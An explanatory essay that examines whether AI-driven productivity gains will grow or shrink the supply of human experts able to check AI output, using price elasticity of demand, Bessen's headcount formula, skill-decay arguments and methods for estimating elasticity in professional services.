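# Demand elasticity and the supply of human experts able to check AI

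## The question and the terms it needs

Expert oversight of AI means having people who know a field check what AI systems produce in it. How much of this a society can do depends on how many such people it has, and AI changes that number. When AI lets each professional produce more, a profession may shrink because fewer people can do the same work, or grow because the work gets cheaper and buyers want more of it. The outcome depends largely on how buyers respond to a lower price.

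Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each draft 100 contracts a year for small businesses, and 1,000 engineers each inspect 500 lifts a year. AI then doubles the amount of work each of them can finish, and the price of both services halves. Many small businesses had been going without a lawyer or copying old contracts. At the lower price, small businesses buy three times as many contracts, 300,000 a year, which takes 1,500 lawyers. Lift owners still order 500,000 inspections a year, because the law requires two for each lift and nobody orders a third just because it is cheaper. Those inspections now take only 500 engineers.

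The figures are invented, but the terms apply to any profession. Headcount is the number of people who work as experts in a field, whether or not they can check AI output well. Output per expert is the amount of finished work one expert accounts for in a given time, with whatever tools are in use. Output per expert doubled in both trades, but headcount rose by half among the lawyers and fell by half among the engineers.

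They differ in their price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if a one percent price cut raises the quantity bought by more than one percent, and inelastic if the rise is smaller. Lift inspection is a case of fixed demand, where the quantity hardly changes with price. Sometimes demand is fixed because people already have all they need (a household files one tax return, however cheap the accountant). Sometimes a law or a budget sets the amount, as when a health service pays for a given number of screenings.

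Employment can fall even when sales grow. If the small businesses had bought only 30 percent more contracts, the lawyers would have sold more than ever, but there would have been work for only 650 of them. When output per expert doubles, sales must also double to keep everyone employed. In the simplest case, the whole price of a contract pays for lawyers' time and lawyers pass the whole saving on to buyers, so total spending on contracts equals lawyers' total earnings. At unchanged pay, there is then room for more lawyers only if total spending rises, which requires elastic demand. In practice, part of the price covers software, premises and insurance, and firms may keep some of the saving, so demand has to respond more strongly before headcount grows. The economist James Bessen has supplied a formula for this relation.

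### Who counts as an expert overseer

An expert overseer is a person with enough skill in a field to find errors in AI output there, and the time and authority to act on them. The 1,500 lawyers do not automatically qualify. A skilled lawyer with four minutes for each contract will miss things that a careful reading would catch. An engineer who sees that an AI-written inspection report is wrong, but has no power to withhold the certificate, cannot stop it from being issued. Someone with time and signing authority who never learned to draft a contract will not know what is missing from one.

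The definition is close to the one in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The person must be able to change what the system does or what follows from it, know enough about the situation to see a risk and how to avert it, be able to stay attentive and carry out a decision, and want to reduce the risk. Authority belongs to the first condition and skill to the second. For example, a physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. Time pressure can undermine both conditions. Exhaustion weakens the third, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it does not flag.

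Effective oversight has a fourth condition, motive, which skill, time and authority don't cover. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and also invite only the strongest candidates, two duties that can conflict. A count of expert overseers therefore slightly overstates the number of effective ones. Their account is also conceptual, and the experiments they review on whether human oversight works show mixed results.

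European Union law has a similar list. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them "the necessary support", which may or may not include enough time. This duty does not apply yet. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, has warned that adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes, often because that person has too little control over the system.

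A field can have plenty of qualified people and still get little checking from them, because their attention also costs money. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes research by Bastani and Cachon on this cost. When an AI system is nearly always right, its reviewer spends the day confirming correct answers, and the pay needed to keep that reviewer checking consistently rises sharply as errors become rarer. A rational manager may then delay adopting the better tool, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers alert.

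### The worry, and the case against it

AI may remove the work that trains the people who can check it. People learn to recognise a bad contract by drafting contracts, and they stay good at it by drafting more. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the original argument, about industrial plants and aircraft, that an operator who only monitors an automatic system loses the skill to take over when it fails. The paper also reported a concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have.

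The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, applies this to AI. The better a system gets, the more work people hand to it and the less practice they have, so a more capable system can end up with weaker supervision. The article's example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, but it includes no measurement of when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. Its strongest evidence on human error comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots missed or followed the automation's mistakes in around 55 percent of cases although they could have checked the information themselves. This is evidence of automation bias, which can affect pilots whose flying skills are intact, so it does not establish that skill has decayed.

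Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this worry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience, so verification becomes the scarce resource. Two processes then shrink the supply of people who can verify. People build expertise through routine work, so automating entry-level tasks leaves fewer of them to become verifiers, which the paper calls the "Missing Junior Loop". Meanwhile, senior experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. This is theory, and the paper acknowledges that practice on AI-made simulations might offset the loss by helping people reach mastery faster.

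In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) looks back on two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, as a junior staffer under President Clinton and as chair under President Obama. He believes that AI directed by senior people could now do 95 percent of the junior job, which consisted of short analyses, memos on new data and drafts of reports. He does not think it could do the chair's job of briefing the President and testifying to Congress. He also says that he would not be the person he is without the junior job and the mentoring that came with it. Furman is judging his own past from memory, but he has done both jobs. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, adds that the people best able to supervise AI are approaching retirement just as employers cut the career path that would train their successors.

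The opposing view starts from the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as steam engines came to need less coal for a given task, Britain burned more coal in total, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. The paradox is a result of elastic demand. In a note from Apollo (2026), the investment firm's chief economist, Torsten Slok, applies the same reasoning to expert labour. He expects that as AI lowers the cost of legal, accounting and consulting work, the market will expand and the number of firms and workers in it will grow, which he calls the "Jevons employment effect". A commentary from the University of Illinois's Gies College of Business (2026) makes the same case by pointing out that spreadsheets did not eliminate accountants.

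Apollo's chart of the expanding market is labelled "Illustration", so Slok is reasoning by analogy about the professions he names. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, the Fortune reporter Jake Angelo (2026) explains that the analogy holds only if there is unmet demand that a lower price can release. Small businesses that go without contracts are an example, but a lower price would not release more demand for inspecting lifts that already get their two inspections. Angelo also gives a less optimistic history of accounting, in which software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the wider industry grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants.

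Rising demand may also have little to do with price. Slok (2026), in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, cites radiology, where the cost of scans fell by 70 percent and both scans and radiologists' jobs increased. But the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) attributes the demand for radiologists partly to an ageing population. Elasticity measures only the increase caused by the lower price.

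The two camps are also arguing about different quantities, since Slok's claim concerns headcount and the worry concerns skill. The legal trade could hire 500 people who approve AI drafts all day and end up with fewer expert overseers than before. The number of lift inspectors could halve, and they could still be good at catching errors if those who remain keep inspecting some lifts themselves. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, includes a middle position in its chart of the AI jobs debate, in which workers shift toward supervising AI and doing tasks that complement it. If that happens, a healthy employment figure will be little evidence that the supervision is any good.

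### From jobs to overseers

An estimate of how much checking a field will be able to do therefore has to start with jobs and continue through four more steps, each using the result of the one before.

The first step is to forecast how many experts will be employed. This depends on how much AI raises output per expert, how far the price of their work falls, and how much more of it buyers then want.

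The second step concerns new entrants. A headcount forecast gives the number of posts but not who will fill them. The training pipeline is the set of junior jobs and training posts through which beginners become experts, and it can shrink faster than the profession itself. Firms that need 500 lift engineers instead of 1,000 may find it easiest to stop recruiting and wait for people to retire. Some years later they have 500 engineers, nearly all well into their careers, and hardly anyone training to replace them. A growing profession can have the same problem if all the growth is in senior posts.

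The third term is retained skill, which is how many of the people in the job can still find errors. The natural measure is the unaided detection rate, the share of errors that a person finds without help from an automated checker. The measure excludes this help because a good automated checker can hide a decline in its user's skill. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI verifies AI, the two may share blind spots. Human checkers matter most for the errors that fall in those blind spots.

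The fourth step is checking work. Output per expert has doubled in both trades, so each lawyer now answers for 200 contracts a year instead of 100, and each engineer for 1,000 inspections instead of 500. Elastic demand saved the lawyers' jobs but did not reduce the load on each lawyer. Whether experts can check this much work depends on how their output doubled. If AI does the drafting and the lawyer still reads every clause as closely as before, no checking has been lost. If part of the gain came from reading less closely, some of the extra output is effectively unchecked. Checking capacity is the amount of AI output that the available experts can check to a stated standard. The estimate compares it with the amount that needs checking, which is mainly work where errors have serious consequences.

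If capacity falls short, the last step is to choose remedies. The World Economic Forum article suggests regular practice without the system, such as pilots get by flying without autopilot, and rules that require overseers to show they can override it. Other options include subsidizing junior posts that no longer cover their cost, or letting AI do less of the work. The choice should depend on the step at which the shortage arose. For example, extra trainees will do little for a lawyer who has the skill and authority to check contracts but only four minutes for each.

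## Turning a productivity gain into a forecast of expert jobs

In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) derives his formula for headcount from a short model of the textile industry, which also works for lawyers or lift engineers. He assumes that labour is the only cost and that firms compete, so the price settles at cost.

Let A stand for output per expert, L for headcount, w for an expert's pay and p for the price of one unit of work. Each unit takes 1/A of an expert's time, so it costs w/A to produce, and competition brings the price down to that cost:

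p = w/A

Let D(p) stand for the quantity that buyers want at price p. L experts produce A × L units, and in balance they produce what buyers order, so A × L = D(p). Dividing by A gives headcount:

L = D(p)/A

A rise in A affects headcount in two ways. One percent more output per expert means that a given amount of work needs one percent fewer experts. It also lowers the price by one percent, and buyers respond by ordering ε percent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The net effect is

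d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1

The left side is the percentage change in headcount for each one percent rise in output per expert. Headcount grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Over a large change these percentages compound. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling A multiplies headcount by 2 to the power ε − 1. Headcount falls to 0.62 of its old level at ε = 0.3, does not change at ε = 1, and rises to 1.41 times its old level at ε = 1.5. The elasticity was about 1.6 for the contract lawyers, who sold three times as much at half the price, and zero for the lift engineers.

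Faster progress in AI makes these effects larger but does not reverse them. In a 2019 column, Bessen explains that elasticity determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and productivity growth determines how fast. If A rises tenfold, a profession with ε = 0.3 keeps a fifth of its jobs, while one with ε = 1.5 ends up with more than three times as many as before.

A doubling is a convenient round number, but it is larger than most measured gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives typical gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. A gain of 25 percent would change headcount to 0.86 times its old level at ε = 0.3 and 1.12 times at ε = 1.5. The measured gains probably understate what current systems can do. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ranges, but the review was finished in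 September 2025 and so covers only older tools. Over 70 percent of the experiments it covers also used simple, well-defined tasks.

### When experts are only part of the price

For most professions the simple formula needs two corrections. Let s be the expert share of cost, the part of the price that pays for expert labour. A one percent rise in A then lowers the cost of a unit by only s percent of its price. If θ is the pass-through, the part of the saving that reaches buyers, the price falls by θs percent and orders rise by θsε percent. The work still needs one percent less expert time per unit, so the change in headcount becomes

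θsε − 1

The break-even elasticity, at which extra demand exactly offsets the labour saved, is now 1/(θs) instead of 1. If half the price pays for experts, it is 2 when buyers get the whole saving and 4 when they get half. Where a fee schedule fixes the price, θ is zero until somebody revises the schedule, and headcount falls by one percent for each one percent rise in output per expert.

The expert share, s, enters through a formula that the British economist John Hicks derived in 1932 for how strongly demand for an input to production responds to that input's price. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) restates a simple version, in which the response is (1 − s)σ + sε, where σ measures how easily firms can swap this input for others. The formula applies here because a rise in output per expert works like a cut in the price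 of expert labour. If every contract needs a fixed amount of office space and software alongside the lawyer's work, σ is zero and only sε is left. If firms can use the cheaper expert work in place of other inputs, σ is positive and headcount is somewhat higher than θsε − 1 implies.

Chirinko and Mallick also correct an error in Hicks's derivation, which treated the input's share of cost as constant. In general the share changes as relative prices change, which matters when the productivity gain is large. Suppose a service costs 100, of which 50 pays for experts. Doubling A cuts the expert part to 25 and the price to 75, so the expert share falls from a half to a third. At ε = 1.5, buyers order 54 percent more. Each unit takes half the expert time, so total expert hours fall by 23 percent even though demand is elastic.

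To keep everyone employed, orders would have to double when the price falls by a quarter, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4. This is between the break-even elasticities at the old expert share (2) and the new share (3).

The table gives headcount, as a multiple of its old level, after output per expert doubles, assuming pay stays the same and the AI costs nothing.

| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 3 | Break-even elasticity |
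|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are the whole cost, full pass-through | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Experts are half the cost, full pass-through | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| Experts are half the cost, half the saving passed on | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 5.2 |

The corrections make little difference when demand barely responds to price, because the profession shrinks by nearly half with or without them. They matter most for the professions optimists cite, where demand is elastic and the simple formula predicts growth.

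Other costs also limit how much headcount can grow. In the example, the price cannot fall below 50 even if expert time becomes free. If A rises tenfold, the price is 55, and at ε = 1.5 headcount falls to about a quarter of its old level, whereas under the simple formula it would more than triple. Even at ε = 3, where doubling A raises headcount by 19 percent, a tenfold rise lowers it by 40 percent. A profession can therefore grow through the first few years of AI adoption and shrink later, even if buyers respond to price in the same way throughout.

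### Cheap AI and barely cheaper AI

So far this section has considered only AI that makes experts faster, but AI can also take over some of their tasks completely. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this automation and divide its effect on the demand for labour into two parts. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for the remaining human tasks because production has become cheaper.

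The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the AI is than the person. Suppose a contract costs 100, all of it lawyers' time, and AI replaces half of that time. If the AI costs 5 per contract, the price falls to 55, and an elasticity of about 1.2 is enough to keep every lawyer employed. If the AI costs 45, the price falls only to 95. The lawyers lose just as many tasks, but keeping them all employed now requires an elasticity of about 13.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the second "so-so technologies" and consider them a greater threat to employment than brilliant ones. A forecast should therefore account for what firms pay for the AI, including any licence fees and the cost of fixing its mistakes.

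In *Automation*, a review of this research, Restrepo (2023) puts both effects into one equation. Compared with firms that do not automate, a firm's employment changes by (ε − λ) times its productivity gain, minus the displacement. Here λ measures how readily the firm can substitute one task for another. If every contract needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, λ is zero and the equation has the same form as the corrected formula above, which weighs extra demand against lost expert time.

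Technology also creates new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Checking AI drafts could become one of these tasks, but new tasks have not always made up for lost ones. They estimate that in the United States, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital do not explain, so anything else that moved those shares could distort the estimates.

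A headcount forecast needs to include any time experts spend on new tasks for each unit of work, because that time lowers output per expert. If AI saves a lawyer five hours on a contract but adds one hour of checking, the net saving is four hours.

### Why elasticity falls as needs are met

The calculations so far keep the elasticity constant, but it usually falls as a product gets cheaper. Bessen's explanation goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently in different uses. If stone gets cheaper, builders start to use it in place of brick, and later to pave roads. Buyers pay for every use worth more to them than the price, so each price cut adds the uses worth less than the old price but more than the new one.

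Suppose small businesses could use a million contracts a year, and the value of a contract to them is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. At a price of $900 they buy only the most valuable tenth, which is enough work for 1,000 lawyers at 100 contracts each. Output per lawyer then doubles four times, and the price halves each time.

| Price | Contracts bought | Contracts per lawyer | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
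| $900 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $450 | 550,000 | 200 | 2,750 |
| $225 | 775,000 | 400 | 1,938 |
| $112.50 | 887,500 | 800 | 1,109 |
| $56.25 | 943,750 | 1,600 | 590 |

The first halving of the price multiplies sales by more than five, because so few businesses were buying before. By the last halving, nearly every useful contract already exists, so sales rise by only 6 percent. With values spread evenly, the elasticity is the price divided by $1,000 minus the price, which gives 9 at a price of $900, 1 at $500 and 0.06 at $56.25.

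Bessen proves that demand is also elastic above some price and inelastic below it when the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution. If a product starts out expensive enough and productivity keeps rising, employment in the industry first grows and then shrinks.

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017, revised 2019) tests this on two centuries of data from three American industries. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

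Jobs in all three industries rose and then fell. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles grew nearly 30-fold, but Americans ended up buying 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Early in that century, the average adult owned one set of clothes. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition caused some of that loss, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

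Bessen's curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person, but this is weaker support than it looks, since many smooth curves would fit a series that climbs steeply and then levels off. The timing is better evidence, because consumption took off after particular inventions made each product cheaper: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Bessen also disputes the view that jobs disappear when productivity gains are too small. Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the decades when employment rose and in those when it fell, so something else must have changed.

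An elasticity measured today applies only near today's price. This holds for the professions too, although Bessen does not claim that markets for AI-assisted work will follow the same curve. Demand for cotton took well over a century to go from elastic to inelastic, while the price fell about a thousandfold after inflation. Markets move along the curve mainly because prices fall, so a profession whose work becomes very cheap within ten years could go through both the growth and the decline in that time. Bessen limits his forecasts to 10 or 20 years partly for this reason.

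### Where the formula stops applying

The formula assumes that an expert works on every unit. If AI finishes some units alone, extra demand for the service no longer means extra demand for experts. The 300,000 contracts that small businesses bought at the lower price gave work to 1,500 lawyers. If AI completes 60 percent of those contracts without a lawyer, only 600 lawyers have work. Headcount drops below the original 1,000 once AI handles more than a third of the contracts alone. No expert checks the contracts AI handles alone before they reach the client.

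For this reason, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a second condition to the Jevons paradox. Demand must be elastic, and the occupation must also involve work in which technology cannot easily replace human skill. Bessen expected complete replacement to remain rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But his 2018 forecast rested partly on how badly AI then failed at many human tasks. AI has improved so much since then that this argument cannot settle whether complete replacement will remain rare.

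Cost may still keep people involved. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that making a good system nearly perfect can cost many times more than making it good, so firms often save most by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11 percent of the labour cost of tasks that involve computer vision, mostly by partial automation. The share rises sharply if one provider can spread the development cost over many firms, as sellers of AI services do. They expect it to be considerably larger once language models are included.

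Imas and Shukla (2026) add in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that complete automation is most attractive in jobs with few tasks. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks keeps paying the worker, but if that task is the only one left, automating it saves the whole salary. They worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, who do many tasks that depend on one another.

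Ageing, rising incomes and improvements in the service can also raise demand, whatever happens to the price. A profession with ε = 0.3 whose output per expert doubles over 20 years would shrink to 0.62 of its original size if demand responded only to price. If an ageing population also added 2 percent a year to demand, the profession would end up at 0.91 of its original size. A forecast should include that growth as a separate term. Treating it as a response to lower prices would overestimate the elasticity, and the forecast would then predict too many jobs if AI progress sped up and ageing did not.

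Finally, the formula assumes that pay stays the same and that a growing profession can find more people. Many professions cannot, because they require licences or limit training places. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that higher demand for labour leads to some mix of more jobs and higher pay, depending on how easily the supply of workers can expand.

Suppose that output per expert doubles, that experts' pay is the only cost and that ε = 1.5. With free entry, the price would fall by 50 percent and headcount would rise by 41 percent. If licences hold headcount where it is, output only doubles, so the price falls by 37 percent and each expert earns 26 percent more. Buyers get less of the service than they would with free entry, and the number of potential overseers does not grow.

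When demand is inelastic, a cap on licences does not protect headcount, because the profession needs fewer people than the cap allows. Lower pay can then save some jobs by making the service even cheaper. AI could also weaken a cap over time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest it may make licensing exams easier to prepare for, which would bring more people into the profession.

### When AI competes for the job itself

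*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It has 300 human workers and 25 firms that start with eight positions each. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and they dismiss a person if an AI system would save more than the dismissal costs. People find openings slowly, but each AI system without a job applies to five firms every period. Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without it. In the main version, AI costs 70 percent of a human wage.

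At ε = 1.5, the lowest elasticity in the study, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points, and about 22 fewer people had jobs. At ε = 2, the rise was 4.1 points, and 12 fewer people had jobs. The rise was 0.7 points at ε = 4 and 0.3 at ε = 8, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. AI ended up with about a third of the jobs at every elasticity, but firms grew more at higher elasticities. At ε = 2, they had 312 positions with AI and 250 without it, which did not make up for the positions that AI filled. At ε = 4, their growth almost made up for those positions.

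Bessen's formula would have predicted more jobs in all four cases, since every elasticity is above 1. The results differ mainly because AI in Bessen's model raises each worker's output, so every extra order still needs some human work, while in Fofanah's it fills whole positions, including many of the new ones created by growth. Higher elasticity helps human workers in both models, but in Fofanah's, job losses don't turn into gains at an elasticity of 1.

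The simulation also supports the argument about so-so technologies. When Fofanah raised the cost of AI from 70 percent of a human wage to 100 percent, unemployment rose by 9.2 points instead of 4.1. Firms no longer dismissed anyone, but they expanded much less and still filled many of their openings with AI. A profession could lose much of its human workforce this way without layoffs.

Fofanah chose simple parameters to show a mechanism, and says that the results are not estimates for real markets. Wages in the model cannot adjust, and each worker's ability is a single number, so the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some parts of a job well and others badly. It describes a field reasonably well if clients can use an AI system in place of an expert, but poorly if a licensed person must still sign every piece of work.

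Its elasticities also describe the customers of a single firm. A law firm that cuts its prices can take clients from its rivals, so demand for its work may be very elastic. If every law firm cuts its prices, none gains clients from its rivals, and the only new work comes from people who had been going without a lawyer. Restrepo likewise assumes that a firm's elasticity is above 1, while that of a whole industry can be below 1. Headcount in a profession depends on the elasticity of the whole market, so the growth of individual firms after they adopted AI cannot show that the profession will grow.

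## Finding out how far demand in a field responds

Besides the gain in output per expert, a headcount forecast needs the expert share of cost, the pass-through and the elasticity. Firms' accounts usually show the expert share, and past price changes give some idea of the pass-through. The elasticity is the hardest to find. Public debate about AI and jobs mostly relies on exposure, a different number that contains no information about demand.

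### What exposure measures count

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. It counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it. About 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Imas and Shukla complain that people take "80% exposed" to mean that 80 percent of a job will disappear, which the paper never claimed.

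Most of these measures start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and how important they are. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe several ways of scoring the tasks or jobs. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Webb took verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and searched for them in the task descriptions. Eloundou and colleagues had ChatGPT score the tasks. None of these methods involves asking what a service costs, who pays for it or how much more of it they would buy.

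Exposure is also a poor guide to output per expert, because most scores add up tasks as if each had no effect on the others. Imas and Shukla contrast this with a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a lawyer spends two hours on each of four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks at the same quality, the lawyer can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 64. If the AI does its two tasks only half as well as the lawyer did, output stays at 16, even though the exposure score is 50 percent in both cases.

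The exposure scores predict where people use AI, but they don't forecast employment. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, argues that they are better than most people think, because the 2023 scores closely matched how people in different occupations used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. But Brookings, a think tank, notes in a 2026 review that several clerical jobs rank high on exposure and low on current use.

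Exposure to AI may best predict job losses where demand is fixed. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) tests whether exposure predicts vacancies in the British civil service. The link was weak in the first year after ChatGPT's release, but from the second year on, more exposed roles had clearly fewer vacancies. Laws and budgets determine most of what a government department does, so doing the work faster need not increase demand for it. But the study did not measure demand, so fixed demand is only one possible explanation.

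The pattern is less clear in the wider American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by about 6 percent overall.

### Why the elasticity is usually missing

Economists can estimate elasticities for groceries because supermarket scanners record the price and quantity of every sale. Such records are rare for professional services. Lawyers and consultants agree fees in private, no two jobs are quite alike, and an insurer or a government often pays the bill.

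*Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who has since become Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, has called for a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data. Price elasticities for services should be a priority, since Imas and Shukla name the elasticity of demand and the number of tasks in a job as the two variables that decide whether exposure to AI helps or harms workers. Monthly job figures can't replace this data. Yank-Jacobs explains that if the technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, that does not mean AI coding agents displaced 57,000 developers.

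OpenAI has tried to fill the gap with a language model. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) gave a version of GPT-5.4 descriptions of about 900 occupations. For each one, Richmond asked how much more of the occupation's output customers would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent and its quality stayed the same. The answers ranged from almost no response to elasticities well above 1. Richmond combined them with measures of exposure to AI and of how much the work requires a person, and estimated that 12 percent of American jobs could grow because of AI, 18 percent are at higher risk of automation, and 24 percent may shrink while still needing people.

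The method covers nearly every occupation, but it produces educated guesses. Richmond instructed the model to keep the elasticity near zero where emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets, insurance payments or licensing limit demand, so the low figures for health care and public services partly reflect that assumption. Richmond also lists home health aides among the occupations with the least elastic demand, although the model gave them an elasticity of 0.8 and gave teachers only 0.3 to 0.45. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose most among people in the jobs that were supposed to change least, by 0.6 percentage points compared with 0.3 in each of the other groups. Richmond says that the elasticities are no substitute for good causal evidence and that the categories are not forecasts.

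### What the published estimates measure

The best-known experiment on demand for a professional service is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1982. Researchers randomly assigned several thousand people to insurance plans under which they paid between nothing and 95 percent of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. People who paid more used less care. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning et al., 1987) estimated the price elasticity at about 0.2, which means that halving the price would raise use of care by only about 15 percent.

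Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own insurance, but it does not settle how AI will affect a medical specialty. The experiment is half a century old and covers medical care as a whole. The yearly limit also complicates the estimate, because further care is free once a patient reaches it. Most importantly, the experiment changed the price patients paid. If AI makes a diagnosis cheaper to produce but the patient's charge stays the same, the patient has no new reason to ask for more.

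Where care is free, waiting does some of what a price would do to limit demand. *Rationing by Waiting Lists* (Martin and Smith, 1999) compared small areas of England and found that longer waits reduced demand for routine surgery only modestly. This suggests that shorter waits would not attract a large number of new patients, at least for surgery.

Richmond also compares the model's figures for teachers with Angerhofer and colleagues' estimate of 0.72 from Wisconsin. That number appears to describe demand for teachers' labour, while the model estimated demand for what teachers provide. Under Hicks's formula, if teachers' pay is half the cost of schooling and schools cannot replace teachers with anything else, an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers implies 1.44 for schooling. If schools can replace some teachers with other staff or software, the figure for schooling is lower. Before using a published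 elasticity, a forecaster has to check what was bought, by whom and at which price.

### Making an estimate for one profession

The first step is to choose a unit that buyers order. "Legal services" is too broad. A small business can do without a new supplier contract but cannot ignore a lawsuit, so the two need separate estimates. It also helps to distinguish the people who use a service from those who pay for it and those who decide how much to order. For example, a doctor may order a test that an insurer pays for and a patient waits three weeks to have. Cutting the insurer's cost changes the number of tests only if it changes the doctor's or the patient's decision, or the insurer's rules.

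The next step is to identify what limits demand. For a private client it is usually the fee. In a public health service it may be the wait, and for a busy company it may be the hours its own staff spend explaining the problem to a consultant. AI can also make a service better, quicker or more convenient, and Richmond notes that all these improvements can shift demand in ways a price elasticity only partly captures.

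Past changes in the price of the work are the best local evidence of how far demand responds. A government may have abolished a minimum fee, a subsidy may have ended, or earlier software may have made the work cheaper. Suppose the fee for a contract fell from $1,000 to $800 in one region and sales rose from 10,000 to 12,500 a year. On a logarithmic scale, which gives proportional rises and falls equal weight, the elasticity is 1.0. If sales also rose by 5 percent in a neighbouring region where the fee did not change, the price cut accounts for only a 19 percent rise, and the elasticity is 0.78. If lawyers' pay is the whole cost, doubling output per lawyer would leave headcount unchanged at an elasticity of 1.0 and cut it by 14 percent at 0.78.

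The comparison works only if the price fell across the whole market, not just at one firm, and buyers have had enough time to notice the new price and change their habits. An estimate from a period when the service was much more expensive will probably be too high now, since elasticity tends to fall as the price falls.

Where no price has changed, backlogs and unmet need partly indicate demand. A backlog shows that people want the service on current terms, but it supports jobs only until the experts have cleared it. Suppose a skin clinic gets 10,000 new referrals a year and treats 10,000 patients, with 12,000 more on its waiting list. If AI then lets the same staff treat 12,500 a year, they can stay fully busy for nearly five years clearing the list. After that, the clinic needs a fifth fewer staff unless shorter waits have attracted new patients. Employment figures from those five years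 would not reveal the coming fall.

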